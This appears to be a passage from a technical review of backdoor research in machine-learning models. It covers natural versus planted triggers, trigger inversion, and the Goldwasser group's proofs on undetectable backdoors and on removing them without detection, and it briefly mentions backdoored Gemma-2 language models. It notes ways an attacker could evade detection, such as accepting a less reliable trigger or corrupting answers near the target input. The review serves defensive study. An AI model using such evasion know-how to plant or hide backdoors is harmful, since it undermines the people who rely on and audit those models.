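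They next searched for natural triggers directly in road-sign classifiers. For each model, they optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background, to cause consistent misclassification. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, similar to the planted triggers. Some patches on backdoored models were rediscovered planted triggers. Excluding those, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch on a sign seems to have reached an ASR above 80%. (The final report's sentence on this appears to lack a "not", but the results before it support this reading.) Planted triggers almost always had an ASR of 100%.

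That gap helps a defender who uses trigger inversion, because a patch that works 70% of the time is probably natural. But this assumes attackers want a very reliable trigger. If an attacker accepted 70%, the trigger might be hard to tell from an ordinary weakness.

The last study used a model that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of site with 67% accuracy. The testers asked whether circumstances such as the time of day changed its error rate on a given kind of site. If the model makes $m$ errors on $n$ pictures from one period and $m'$ errors on $n'$ pictures from the rest of the day, the score is:

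$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}, \qquad p=\frac{m}{n},\quad p'=\frac{m'}{n'},\quad p^*=\frac{m+m'}{n+n'}$$

$S$ is 4.3 when one group has 60 errors in 100 pictures and the other has 30 in 100. For military facilities, its absolute value reached 14.3 for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning, and 15.5 for a band of five map zones. The testers chose the most extreme of many periods and bands, which inflates the scores, but chance alone would hardly produce values this large. However, the hour and the map zone may only be proxies for something else, such as the country, and an attacker cannot change a military base's map zone to fool a classifier.

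None of these studies measured the effect of natural Trojans on false alarms. The testers proposed checking whether models with higher vulnerability scores set off more false alarms, but left this to future work. They concluded from the patch experiment that natural weaknesses did not seem to be distorting the programme's results. The experiments therefore do not fully support the final report's summary, which presents natural Trojans as a common complication for defenders.

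A chapter on natural Trojans in language models adds little, because it measures how strongly models attend to planted trigger words. Its comparison of clean and backdoored Gemma-2 models used five prompts per trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no feasible test will detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for certain kinds of task, a defender can still remove backdoors without detecting them.

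In this setting, the attacker supplies a model $\tilde f$ that is accurate on average but may be wrong on any inputs the attacker chose. A mitigator is a procedure that can query $\tilde f$ and, in some versions, draw fresh labelled examples. It is secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a clean model that does not depend on $\tilde f$. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local mitigator takes one input $x^*$ and returns only the answer a clean model would give for it. Either must use fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with enough clean data could simply do that.

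The defender can check the average accuracy of $\tilde f$ on a few samples, but usually has to trust the assumption about the true function, the rule behind the correct labels. The labels only have to follow this rule approximately.

| Mitigator | True function | Guarantee, except with negligible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Fourier-heavy function of $n$ two-valued inputs | The output is statistically almost identical to a clean model |
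| Local | Linear function of $n$ numbers | The answer is within $\delta$ of the clean one for every input, if $\tilde f$ is within $\delta/20n$ of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs |
| Local | Polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ numbers | As for linear functions, but errors can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |

All three results also require inputs spread uniformly over their space. Another version of the linear mitigator assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless. Under that assumption, errors grow more slowly with $n$, and an attacker cannot push the average answer up or down.

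If each two-valued input is written as +1 or −1, any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of their products. The function is "Fourier-heavy" if every non-zero weight is at least some $\tau$ in size, as in decision trees with few levels. Suppose $\tau = 0.3$, and both the true function and $\tilde f$ fit the labels with a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2 = 0.0025$. Their weights for any product can then differ by at most 0.1, so a product's weight in $\tilde f$ is at least 0.2 in size if its true weight is non-zero, and at most 0.1 otherwise.

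A known algorithm can find the products with large weights without trying all $2^n$ of them. The resulting list is almost certainly the same whatever the attacker did. The mitigator takes only this list from $\tilde f$ and estimates the weights from clean labelled samples.

### Working through the linear case

The idea behind the local mitigators dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to correct programs that give wrong answers on some inputs. If $h$ is linear and $h(0)=0$, then for any $u$:

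$$h(x^*) = h(u) + h(x^*-u)$$

The defender picks $u$ at random, queries the model at $u$ and at the shifted input $x^*-u$, and adds the answers. This works in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, where the shifted input is as random as $u$. It fails in a bounded region because the shifted input can fall outside. For example, if inputs lie between −1 and 1, $x^* = 0.9$ and $u = -0.5$ give a shifted input of 1.4. Even when the shifted input falls inside the region, the attacker may have corrupted the model's answers there.

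Goldwasser and colleagues instead query two points $x$ and $x'$ that lie on a straight line from $x^*$, at distances $r$ and $r'$. Along that line a linear function has the form $\alpha r + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the answer at $x^*$ itself. Two points are enough to solve for it:

$$y^* = \frac{r\,\tilde f(x') - r'\,\tilde f(x)}{r-r'}$$

Take the true rule $h(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 1$, and suppose the attacker has made the model answer 9 at $x^* = (0.1, 0.2)$, where the correct answer is 1.5. The points $(0.4, 0.6)$ and $(0.25, 0.4)$ are on one line from $x^*$, at distances 0.5 and 0.25. The model answers correctly at both, with 2.8 and 2.15:

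$$y^* = \frac{0.5 \times 2.15 - 0.25 \times 2.8}{0.25} = \frac{0.375}{0.25} = 1.5$$

The defender never submits $x^*$ to the model, so whatever trigger it contains has no effect.

Each query has to look like an ordinary random input, or the attacker could prepare for it. The defender therefore draws $x$ uniformly from the whole region, then chooses $x'$ on the same line with a distance $r'$ drawn from the density

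$$q(r') = \frac{n\,r'^{\,n-1}}{t^n}, \qquad 0 \le r' \le t$$

where $t$ is the distance from $x^*$ to the edge of the region in that direction. Choosing uniformly along the line would put too many points near $x^*$. From the centre of a ten-dimensional ball, half of such choices would fall within half the radius, whereas only one in 1,024 random points in the ball does. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, queries only near $x^*$. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting every answer in that neighbourhood.

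The defender repeats the calculation with many pairs of points and takes the median. If $\tilde f$ is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 32% of the pairs kept can be misleading, so the median is still sound.

Small errors are a bigger problem. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, almost all random points lie near the edge, so $r$ and $r'$ are nearly equal, and dividing by their difference magnifies any error roughly in proportion to $n$. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072, and the model would have to be accurate to about 0.0000016 on 99% of inputs to guarantee an answer to within 0.1.

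For polynomials, some growth of this kind is unavoidable. On a ball of radius 1, the functions $0$ and $1 - \lVert x \rVert^2$ differ by 1 at the centre, but in 3,072 dimensions they differ by less than 0.02 on all but about one in a trillion random inputs. A model that always outputs 0 therefore looks accurate whichever function is correct, and querying it cannot show which value is right at the centre.

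### What takes the place of the format

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no mitigator can beat training from scratch on every possible task. If the true labels followed no pattern, the model's answer to one query would give no information about any other input, so the defender would need about as many queries and samples as it takes to learn the task from scratch. The researchers note that in 2024 Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu used cryptographic assumptions to find a similar limit for defenders who can read the model's weights.

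To defend a model without knowing the trigger, a defender must therefore know something about the task. For the linear mitigator, this knowledge is a rule that links the correct answer at one input to the correct answers at others. Such an assumption has an advantage over those behind Neural Cleanse and STRIP because it is about the task rather than the attacker. An attacker cannot break it by making the trigger larger, fainter or specific to one class.

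The queries still depend on the input format. Points on a line between two inputs are blends of them, so the method has the same trouble with sentences and traffic records as STRIP, and even a blend of two photographs is not a natural photograph. Real inputs are also far from uniformly spread, since almost every random grid of pixels is noise. To use the same idea on real data, someone would have to find changes that keep an input ordinary and alter the correct answer in a known way. Data augmentation is a modest example, but someone has to design it separately for each format.

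The theorems are far from covering deep networks, which people use mainly for tasks that no linear rule or simple polynomial can handle. Goldwasser and colleagues report no experiments and call their evidence preliminary. They suggest looking for wider families of tasks, or using the model's architecture and weights, which their mitigators ignore. Most removal methods that are nearly format-agnostic do change the weights, but none has a comparable guarantee. TSC's theorem, for instance, gives only an upper bound on the loss for triggered inputs.

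Even a perfect mitigator would only restore the behaviour of a clean model. If the road authority really had put up the blue stickers, a clean model might rely on them too, and anyone could still make it read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign by adding a sticker.
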